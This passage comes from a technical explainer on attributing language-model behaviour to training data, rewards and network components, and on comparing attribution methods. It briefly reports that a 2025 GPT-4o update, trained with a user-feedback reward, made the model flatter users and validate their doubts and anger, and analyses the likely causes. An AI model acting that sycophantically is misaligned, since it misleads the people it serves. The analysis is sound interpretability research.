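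Inferring a teacher's trait from its student is possible but risky. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a student's acquired trait from the change in its weights, without access to the training data. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a student's new preference suggests what the teacher's is but doesn't prove it.

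### Two developer accounts of a reward

Usually only the developer of a deployed model can run these tests, so outsiders depend on what it publishes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes together had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

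Invented scores show how this could work. Training favours whichever answer has the higher total.

| Reward used in training | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward alone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Primary reward plus user feedback | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Primary reward at 80% strength | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Both changes | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Flattery becomes a better answer than the blunt one only when both changes are made. Both are therefore necessary causes, and an explanation that cites only user feedback is incomplete.

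OpenAI's account is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. OpenAI withdrew the update, and the difference between the two versions supports the claim that something in the update caused the sycophancy. To show that the reward was the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without it but with the other changes. The account includes no such run, no measurements of sycophancy and no comparison of how the new reward scored flattering and blunt answers. OpenAI also says it had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time.

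A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) offered better evidence for a less serious habit. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

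That comparison links the reward to the words, but answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would separate the word's effect on the reward from the effect of playfulness. OpenAI also found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the behavior had spread beyond the condition in which training rewarded it.

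The spread makes it harder to choose which cause to cite. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many such mentions in its fine-tuning data and describes a loop in which rewarded answers become training examples for later models. For GPT-5.5, those examples may be the more immediate cause and the reward an earlier one. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a later fall in goblin mentions wouldn't show how much each change contributed. It hasn't reported a run that removed only the reward.

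### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, called rollouts. Each rollout changes the weights, which changes the rollouts the model produces next. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that attribution methods for a fixed dataset miss this effect on later rollouts.

The question "What if this rollout had been missing?" therefore has several answers. Suppose a model mentions goblins with probability 0.1, and each rewarded mention doubles that probability. It happens to mention them in both of two training rounds, so the probability rises to 0.2 and then 0.4. We now remove the first rollout.

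| What happens in the second round | Final probability with the first rollout | Final probability without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the actual second rollout in both cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Draw a new second rollout only after the removal | 0.40 | 0.11 on average | 0.29 |
| Draw a new second rollout in both cases | 0.24 on average | 0.11 on average | 0.13 |

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring rollouts within a single round, when the data is fixed. They study PPO, a common method that limits how much each round can change the model. Each record contains one action with its context and reward, and its TracIn score covers only the training steps in that round. The score is for the record's effect on the log-probability of the action being explained, so a positive score means the record made that action more likely.

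Different records are most influential at different stages of training. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how a program learned to slow down behind another car. In early rounds, the most influential records were cases where slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. In later rounds, they came from situations like the one being explained. An explanation that cites such records should name the round. *RL-IF* (2026) attempts to track influence beyond one round.

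In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a planted habit. He first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten examples that paired the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for some early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier version of this experiment, removing the rollouts that got the bonus and retraining lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

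The attribution scores identified the steps in which the model learned something, rather than the rollouts that taught the habit. Their precision in finding the right rollouts was more than four times chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the habit, did about as well. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. A bonus for one answer creates a difference, so the gradient is large wherever there was a bonus.

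Nautiyal then compared answers to the same prompt, generating new ones because the logs didn't contain the original text. After correcting for fluency, the gradient's direction picked out answers with the habit 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. With a new set of answers from the second model, its figure fell from 62% to 53%. These results are too unstable to justify citing individual rollouts.

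The reward is usually a better cause to cite, because it is clearer what removing it means. The analyst starts from the same weights, sets the bonus to zero, lets the model generate new rollouts throughout, and averages over several runs. The explanation may also need to include the previous training stage. In one of Nautiyal's runs, the model still showed the habit on about 65% of test prompts after he removed the rollouts with the bonus, probably because of the ten examples it had trained on first.

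## Tracing a component back to its training data

Retraining without a reward or a document can show that it caused a behaviour, and ablation can show which part of the network carries the effect, but neither links that part to the training data that produced it. If an explanation of "Quill" cites the induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier mention of the current word, a reader may ask which training examples produced the head. Barez and colleagues regard data attribution as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. They see a practical use for combining the two, since a developer who knew which examples create an unwanted mechanism could filter them out before training the next model.

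### Putting a head in place of the query

The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, not only the loss on a query, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the query's loss with a probe $f$, a number that measures how well a component does its job. They also restrict the calculation to the component's own weights, $\theta_c$:

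$$I_c(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_c}f^{\top}\,H_c^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $H_c$ is the Hessian for the component's weights alone, approximated with EK-FAC. A positive score means that giving the example $z$ more weight in training would strengthen the component. An example that doesn't change the component's weights scores zero, even if it greatly changes the rest of the network.

The probe depends on the component:

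- For a previous-token head, it is the average attention the head pays to the preceding token in random sequences. The calculation covers only the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends.
- For an induction head, it is the amount the head adds directly to the logit of the token it should copy, in random sequences that repeat. The calculation covers all four of the head's matrices.

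Random tokens ensure that the probe measures copying rather than memory of particular phrases. When Chen and colleagues used a probe that checked only whether the induction head attended to the right place, the examples they selected with it had less effect on the head.

Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out indirect effects. A training example that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's ranking does not include this effect. An explanation that cites both heads therefore needs a ranking for each.

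The formula's assumptions also fit poorly here. Kowal and colleagues note that influence functions typically assume training has reached a single best solution, but Chen and colleagues apply them to the first 2,000 training steps, when the weights are still changing quickly. The scores are therefore credible only if retraining confirms them.

### Retraining with and without the top examples

Chen and colleagues tested their rankings on four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every example in the part of training when each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, this was about a million examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

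They then repeated the training with the same random seeds and data order, but either deleted or duplicated the highest-ranked examples. To delete them, they set the examples' gradients to zero so the model would not learn from them. To duplicate them, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. Each change involved about 10% or less of the examples in that stretch of training, except for one insertion of about 12%. The control runs deleted or duplicated the same number of random examples.

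Deleting the examples chosen by influence delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. The random changes had little effect. This held for both types of head and all four model sizes. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues also tried adding examples that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the chosen ones and came from similar sources. The chosen examples still had a larger effect, so a search for repeated phrases wouldn't have worked as well.

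However, the difference didn't last. With or without the top examples, the heads eventually reached similar scores.

### Causes of timing and causes of existence

In the deletion experiments, the head formed without the top examples, so they weren't necessary for it to exist. The duplication experiments added copies to a full training set, so they can't show that the examples alone would have been enough to produce the head. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say the deletion experiments confirm that the examples are "necessary for circuit development", and that the duplication experiments demonstrate their sufficiency. They come close to conceding that neither word fits the head's existence when they call the eventual formation of the heads a "collective property" of the training data.

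One hypothesis is that the learning signal for an induction head builds up steadily and the head appears once the accumulated signal passes a threshold. In a toy model of this, each training step uses 1,000 examples, of which the top 100 contribute 5 units each and the other 900 contribute 500 units between them. The top 10% then supply half of each step's signal, the largest share that Chen and colleagues found among examples with positive scores. The head forms when the accumulated signal reaches a million units.

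| Training data | Units per step | Step at which the head forms |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Top 10% removed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Top 10% duplicated | 1,500 | 667 |
| Random 10% removed | 900 | 1,111 |

At step 1,500, the model trained without the top-ranked examples has no induction head, so those examples are a necessary cause of the head appearing this early rather than later. By step 10,000 all four models have the head, so the same examples can't explain why a model has one rather than none. When a finished model writes "Quill", it uses a head that would have existed without those examples, so an explanation of that output shouldn't cite them as the reason the head exists.

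Other experiments support a steady build-up. High-influence examples were spread evenly over the steps that Chen and colleagues examined, although the head appeared abruptly. When they replaced the top examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top examples from earlier or later steps, these worked better than random replacements. The head kept developing even when they blocked learning from a random 95% of examples.

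Induction heads may still need repetitive text of some kind. Chen and colleagues removed only the highest-ranked examples from a limited stretch of training, so the model saw plenty of other repetition during that stretch and presumably afterward. To find out whether the head needs repetition to exist, they would have to remove repetitive text from the whole training run.

### A property shared by the top examples

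Many of the top-ranked examples were highly repetitive LaTeX and XML. Others were database rows, computer code and apparent garbage, such as a line that repeats "Aczg" over and over. Examples that ranked highly for one induction head tended to rank highly for the others too, but were much less likely to rank highly for heads with other functions.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the structure of these texts mattered more than their content. They had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples from the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction head's score by 10% to 16% in the four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model's top examples worked better than patterns from its own.

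This experimental result supports citing repetition in the corpus rather than any single document. It may also be better to explain induction heads as a group than individually, because changing the data in the 160-million-parameter model strengthened some heads and weakened others. One head's score fell by 0.26.

Nobody has confirmed these findings by retraining a larger model. Chen and colleagues calculated scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the results. The top examples contained looser kinds of repetition, such as tables of monthly figures and lists of similar search phrases. Calculating the scores for the larger model took 384 GPU-hours.

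### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts better. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, so a more negative number means stronger in-context learning. Removing the training examples ranked highest for induction heads weakened in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened it. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

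Comparing models trained with and without the duplicates gives direct evidence that these examples affect both the induction heads and in-context learning, but a change in training data can affect many parts of a network at once. A long, repetitive file might also teach other heads to use distant text, and then in-context learning would improve even if the induction heads contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible. Ablating the induction heads in both sets of models could check this. If the difference in in-context learning disappeared, the induction heads would probably be responsible for it.

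Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which ablating induction heads in trained models impaired learning from examples in the prompt. Together with the retraining results, this makes it likely that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for all of the change.

### Dividing a prediction among weights, steps and examples

Mechanistic Data Attribution starts from a component whose function is already known. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prediction and divides it among all the weights, training steps and training examples at once.

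1. For each training step, take the average slope of the output along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and multiply it by the change in the weights. This gives the exact change in the output, and amounts to applying integrated gradients to weights instead of activations.
2. Split the change in the weights into its sources. With the AdamW optimiser, these are the gradients of current and earlier examples, plus weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly.
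3. Add up the results over the whole training run.

For an output $f$ on input $x$ after $N$ steps, this gives

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_{s,i,k}\bar g_{s,i}(x)\,u_{s,i,k}-R(x)$$

where $\bar g_{s,i}(x)$ is the average slope for weight $i$ during step $s$, $u_{s,i,k}$ is the amount that example $k$ subtracted from that weight in that step, and $R(x)$ is the total effect of weight decay. Adding up the products over all the weights gives a similarity score between the prediction and a training example. Mathematicians call such a score a kernel, which is why Eichin and colleagues describe the trained network as a kernel machine. An analyst can also add up only some of the terms, for example to find how much one family of documents contributed through one layer.

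The method assumes that the output and the loss change smoothly with the weights. Many networks violate this assumption at isolated points, but the calculation can handle those points by convention. The method also needs a record of the weights, batches and optimiser settings at every step. It takes AdamW's rescaling of each update as given, so an example gets no credit for making other examples' updates larger or smaller.

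Even an exact division of the output doesn't give the effect of removing an example. In the four-number model used to explain TracIn, the first training step contributes +5, but skipping it would lower the final prediction by only 0.625. Eichin and colleagues say the framework is "not designed to provide causal explanations". When they used its scores to predict the results of retraining on subsets of dog and cat photographs, it was close to useless, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.06, and so were TracIn and TRAK, which both scored 0.05.

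The scores did better at identifying important weights. Eichin and colleagues set the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of a small image network's weights to zero. The network stayed about as accurate as one pruned with an established method that includes retraining, and its outputs were closer to the original network's. They also tested the division itself on three small networks, and it reproduced every classification decision when they used 100 points to estimate each average slope.

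One of the three was a transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had memorised its training sums by about step 800 but didn't solve all the new ones until step 1,939. According to the scores, the final layer contributed most during memorisation. The attention and MLP layers then developed a general method, and the input and output layers adapted to it. To test this account, Eichin and colleagues copied the finished attention layer and the first part of the MLP into a network whose other weights were random. That network learned to solve new sums within 200 steps, without a memorisation phase. This is causal evidence that the copied layers contain most of what the network needs to generalise, which the scores alone couldn't establish.

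The full calculation produces a separate number for every combination of weight, step, example and output. For a network with a million weights, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, that is $10^{13}$ numbers per output. Adding up terms early avoids storing them all, but the calculation still took about 20 hours on a powerful GPU for small models. Training and retraining those models took less than five hours on part of an older GPU.

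Eichin and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, by simulating one training step from each of 37 saved checkpoints. The scores reproduced the resulting changes in loss almost exactly. According to the scores, MLP layers accounted for most of the early progress, and attention layers contributed more after about step 60,000. Because the training steps were simulated, these results describe what a typical batch would have done at each checkpoint and can't identify any document that influenced the real model.

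### Policies over features

For behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, researchers may not know which component to probe. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead approximate the behaviour with a linear formula. It uses the activations of 75 sparse-autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to answer "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step and estimated how the formula's coefficients would change. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, but also the link between refusal and a feature about religious and ethnic groups.

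These results explain changes in the formula, which only roughly approximates the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six versions, the feature with the largest coefficient in favour of refusal was more active on prompts the model was less likely to refuse.

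Habibi and colleagues also tried removing fine-tuning examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. Automatic removal raised accuracy on 200 test prompts from 79.5% to 80.0%, and removal based on human review of the flagged examples raised it to 84.0%. The model scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning. They trained each version once and didn't test removing the same number of random examples, so the gain could come from a different balance of refusals and ordinary answers in the training data.

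## Deciding between methods that name different causes

Different methods often name different causes for the same output. Gradient attribution may rank one attention head first while ablation ranks another, and two influence methods may select entirely different training documents. Some of these conflicts occur because a method is wrong, and others because the methods measure different things.

### How practitioners have chosen

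In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms about what they do when methods for scoring input features disagree. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

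In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley averages, 66.7% of the time and input times gradient 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that some methods suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. Intuition is especially unreliable when the model may be faulty, because the correct explanation of a faulty model can look implausible.

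Fourteen of the participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% had no principled approach, which is 12 of these 14 people.

Follow-up studies have tried to reduce the disagreement between methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) measured it in text summarisation and tried to reduce it by explaining texts in segments. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Such training doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

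### Four checks

A conflict between methods has four common causes, each with its own check.

| Possible cause | Check | If the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The methods answer different questions | Give them the same metric, foil, units and replacement values | Use the method that fits the reader's question |
| One method approximates badly | Compare both with exact ablation or retraining on a sample | Drop the method that predicts the exact effects worse |
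| The causes are redundant | Remove them separately and together | Cite them as a group |
| The difference is noise | Repeat both methods with other prompts or seeds | Cite only the causes that keep appearing |

This order usually saves work, because testing two methods' accuracy is pointless if they estimate different quantities. But repeating a component method takes little compute, so an analyst may want to measure the noise first.

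### Different questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring input features, uses the function $f=x_1x_2$ at $x_1=x_2=1$ to show how scores depend on the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ differs from its baseline. Both results are correct. The first explains why the output is 1 instead of $f(0,0)$, and the second explains why it is 1 instead of $f(1,0)$.

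The conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured on the defendant data fit this pattern. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, probably because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a slight change, while the other two estimate each feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

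Settings that look like technical details can matter just as much for circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how one integrated-gradients method combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used. On a task about comparing years, the resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them, so two circuits of 100 edges each would have this overlap if they shared about 16.

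An influence function may disagree with retraining about which training data mattered, because it describes an adjustment to the trained model rather than a new training run. An explanation that cites an attention head can't conflict in this way with one that cites a training document, since the head and the document belong to different stages of the same causal chain.

### Poor approximations

Once the questions match, the analyst can compare each method's predictions with exact effects. The sample should include the causes on which the methods differ most and some random ones, since testing only the top of one method's list would miss any causes it ranked too low. For components, MLP blocks are a good place to start, because Arora and colleagues found that they account for much of the disagreement between attribution methods.

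One measure of the error is infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes. In a version for removing components, it is

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_R\left[\Big(\sum_{c\in R}s_c-E_R\Big)^2\right]$$

where $R$ is a randomly chosen set of components, $s_c$ is the score of component $c$, and $E_R$ is the measured effect of removing the whole set. The table applies it to $y=\min(1,a+b)$ at $a=b=1$, where either input is enough.

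| Removed | Actual effect | Predicted by gradient scores (0 and 0) | Predicted by integrated gradients (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity | – | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Integrated gradients does better here, but a test that removed only one input at a time would have given the gradient scores a perfect infidelity of 0. The test should therefore use removals that resemble the ones the explanation is about. No pair of scores fits all three rows, and even the best pair, ⅓ each, has an infidelity of 0.11. This is a sign that the inputs' effects aren't additive.

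The equivalent test for training examples is to retrain the model separately without each method's top 50 documents and without 50 random ones, using several seeds. If the loss on the answer rises by 0.20 without the first method's documents, 0.03 without the second's and 0.02 without the random ones, the first method has found the stronger causes.

Two similar methods may make the same error, so their agreement is a weak substitute for an exact test. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two gradient-based methods shared about 95 of their top 200 edges in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each shared only about 12 with ACDC, which removes edges and measures the result. Even 12 is far more than chance, and the comparison used only ten pairs of prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, includes several kinds of discovery method to make such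 comparisons easier.

### Redundant causes

Suppose one method names cause A and another names cause B. We can determine how the two causes are related by measuring the target metric in four runs of the model: with both, without A, without B, and without either.

| Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Each makes a separate contribution |
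| 3 | 3 | 3 | Both are needed |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | A matters and B doesn't |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Either is enough, or one is a backup for the other |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither matters, or a third cause can replace both |

If the fourth row applies, both methods have found a real cause, and an explanation that cites only one is incomplete. To find out whether B is only a backup, the analyst can remove A while holding B at the value it had in the original run.

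Redundancy may be common in circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested four discovery methods and found that each could produce several high-quality circuits for the same task that had little overlap with one another. A small overlap between two methods' circuits therefore isn't enough to show that either is wrong.

Duplicate training documents cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out tests and influence functions give duplicates identical scores, while TracIn can score them differently. When either copy is enough to teach the model a fact, TracIn may give most of the credit to the copy the model saw first, although removing either copy alone has no effect. Retraining with both copies removed shows that the model's knowledge of the fact depended on the pair.

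### Noise

Repeating a measurement helps rule out noise only if something that could affect the result varies between runs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types that made the same predictions, and found that 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. To rule out noise, the researchers ran the attribution method ten times on one input and got the same scores each time, but the method has no random step, so the scores couldn't have varied. Retraining the models on resampled data would have been a better test of whether the differences were stable.

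For components, the analyst can run each method on several batches of prompts and measure how much its results overlap from batch to batch. If a method's own circuits overlap by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.4 with another method's circuit is no evidence of a real difference between the methods. Changing the task's wording, complexity or subject can also change the circuit substantially. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the top-ranked edges of circuits for variants of one task had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66.

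Using more prompts or a more stable method can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues designed CEAP, a variant of integrated gradients, and report that its results vary much less between batches. CEAP doesn't remove the differences between sentence templates.

### Twelve methods for scoring training data

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families.

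| Family | Methods | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4 | Loss gradients: raw, scaled to equal length, adjusted for the optimiser, or corrected with the Hessian |
| Internal states | 3 | Activations or attention patterns in the model being explained |
| Embeddings | 2 | Vectors from a separate model that represents the meaning of texts |
| Word overlap | 3 | The words that documents share, as in BM25 |

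Researchers fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 random training documents. They calculated the rank correlation between each pair of methods' scores for each query, then averaged the correlations over queries. The average correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

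They also tested whether one method's scores could predict another's choice between two documents:

1. For each query, draw 2,000 random pairs of documents.
2. On 80% of the pairs, fit a logistic regression that uses the difference between the first method's scores to predict which document the second method ranks higher.
3. Measure the accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 0.5.

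Only methods in the same family predicted each other with accuracy consistently above 0.75. Between families, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap and embeddings. Accuracy within a family also depended on the task. The optimiser-adjusted and Hessian-corrected gradients predicted each other with an accuracy of 0.56 on general instruction data, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets.

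Gradient methods and the Hessian-corrected method had almost no correlation over the full rankings, yet they predicted many of each other's pairwise choices. Schoenegger and Roth attribute this to the correction changing the scores but keeping information about which of two documents matters more. They conclude that a low correlation doesn't rule out using one method in place of another.

The test's design suggests a less reassuring explanation. The regression fits a single weight for each query, and this weight can be negative. If two methods rank the documents in exactly opposite orders, the regression learns to reverse the first method's choices and gets every pair right. If the methods agree completely on one query and are exact opposites on another, their correlations of 1 and −1 average to 0, but the accuracy is 100% on both.

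Ignoring ties, the accuracy for one query should be about

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the share of pairs that the methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore requires a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high on most queries and the average correlation is close to zero, the methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others.

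A reversed order is a serious disagreement for an explanation, because the document that one method ranks as most helpful is ranked least helpful by the other. Before substituting a faster method for a slower one, an analyst should check that both rank a few documents in the same order for that query. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a substitute from the same family.

The study also examined which documents each method treated as similar. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates. Gradients and internal states sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because both are standard replies unrelated to solving a task. These differences help explain the low agreement between families of methods, but the study didn't retrain the model without the top documents, so it can't show which family finds the real causes.

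### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains small transformers trained to carry out a specified algorithm with specified components. If a method fails to find the mechanism in such a network, researchers have good reason to doubt its results on other networks.

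A score that identifies the true mechanism can still rank imperfect candidates wrongly, and an analyst of a real model usually has only imperfect candidates. Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness on ten InterpBench networks. In one, it never ranked an altered circuit above the true one, but when they compared two altered circuits, it ranked the worse one higher in 4.5% of pairs with resampling and 18.2% with zero ablation.

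Error rates also varied greatly between known mechanisms. With resampling, faithfulness ranked the worse altered circuit above the better one in 0.7% of pairs in one network and 16.3% in another. On the four tasks with ordinary pretrained models, the rate ranged from 4.4% to 7.8%. An error rate from one known mechanism is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a new task.

Pretrained models also have features that a specified mechanism may lack, such as backup heads, superposition and components that serve many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2 models, the circuits integrated gradients produced for any two tasks had a component-level overlap of at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean logic and for choosing the right name were identical. A method can do well on a network trained for one task and still fail to separate components specific to a behaviour from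 those the model needs for everything. The analyst can check for this by ablating the circuit and measuring how much performance drops on other tasks.

Even a known mechanism may not specify the right answer for every kind of unit. InterpBench lists the components that matter, but Geng and colleagues needed to know which edges matter. Copying the listed edges could have left out real contributions, so they kept every outgoing edge of each listed component. Some of those edges may be unnecessary, and a method that correctly left them out would appear to have missed part of the mechanism.

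Planting a cause in an otherwise ordinary model is a useful compromise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test in which researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. They confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether each attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. Planted causes are usually strong and distinctive, though, so a method that finds them may still miss weaker causes.

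### Whether to average

Averaging helps when methods estimate the same quantity and make different errors. If $n$ scores each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $r$, the error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

If three methods have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, averaging their results reduces the error to 0.58σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 0.97σ. Versions of the same gradient method tend to have correlated errors, so averaging three of them reduces error much less than averaging a gradient method, a learned mask and an ablation.

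Some evidence suggests that combining methods works. In the 2025 competition based on MIB, Mondorf and colleagues averaged edge scores from several versions of attribution patching. Separately, they used a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower pruning method. Each strategy improved on the baseline, and a combination of the two topped the competition's leaderboards. They caution that giving every method equal weight is naive and that their results may not extend beyond the benchmark's models and tasks.

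Averaging the answers to different questions makes an explanation worse. In the $x_1x_2$ example, averaging (½, ½) and (0, 1) gives (¼, ¾), which is correct for neither baseline. Averaging can also hide redundancy. If either A or B alone was enough, but one method scores them (1, 0) and another scores them (0, 1), the average of ½ each makes them look like two partial contributions.

*GRANITE* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions where explanations agree. Someone explaining a single output could likewise check whether the methods agree on prompts like the one that produced it. Disagreement on very different prompts would then matter less.

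### When to report the disagreement

If exact tests favour one method, the explanation should cite the causes that method names. Presenting the other method's causes as equally good would mislead the reader. If the methods answer different questions and the reader needs both answers, the explanation should give both and state the contrast for each.

A disagreement is worth reporting as unresolved when the methods answer the same question, the difference persists across repeats, and the exact tests are inconclusive or impractical. This will often happen with pretraining documents, because few people can retrain a large model. The explanation can then cite the causes all the methods support, list the others as candidates, and name the experiment that would decide between them. An engineer who can test a repair directly may not need to wait for that experiment.

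The explanation should also list every method the analyst ran, including those whose results it doesn't use. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose an attribution method because it supports the claim they want to make about training data. A company accused of training on someone's book, for example, could run all 12 methods and publish only the one that ranked the book lowest.

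## Writing and judging the explanation: a worked case

Suppose a small language model reads "Marta Quill wrote to us in May about the lease. In June, Marta" and continues with "Quill". "Marta" and "Quill" are again one token each. Someone asks why the model didn't write a common word such as "said".

The name should be invented. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that a model can apparently predict some tokens either from the prompt or from its general knowledge of language, and both would help it predict a famous surname. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* also avoids this ambiguity by using a person who appears nowhere in the training data.

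### What to report

Other people can check an explanation if it states the contrast, the intervention, the size of the effect and how much it varies, the causes the analyst tested and rejected, the share left unexplained, and an observation that would refute it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, also want researchers to state the assumptions under which an experiment supports its causal claim. For each core assumption, they ask for a test, an analysis of what changes if it fails, or a finding that would count against it. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and publication details, so the coders couldn't have found such a section in the main text.

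*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist that adds the claim's scope, meaning the models, tasks and prompts it covers.

### The experiments behind all three explanations

The model in this example has 144 attention heads and public training data, and is small enough to retrain. The numbers given for it are illustrative, but numbers cited from named works are real.

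To find candidate heads, the analyst can use the induction score from *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). The model reads $N$ tokens followed by a copy of them, and a head's score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$
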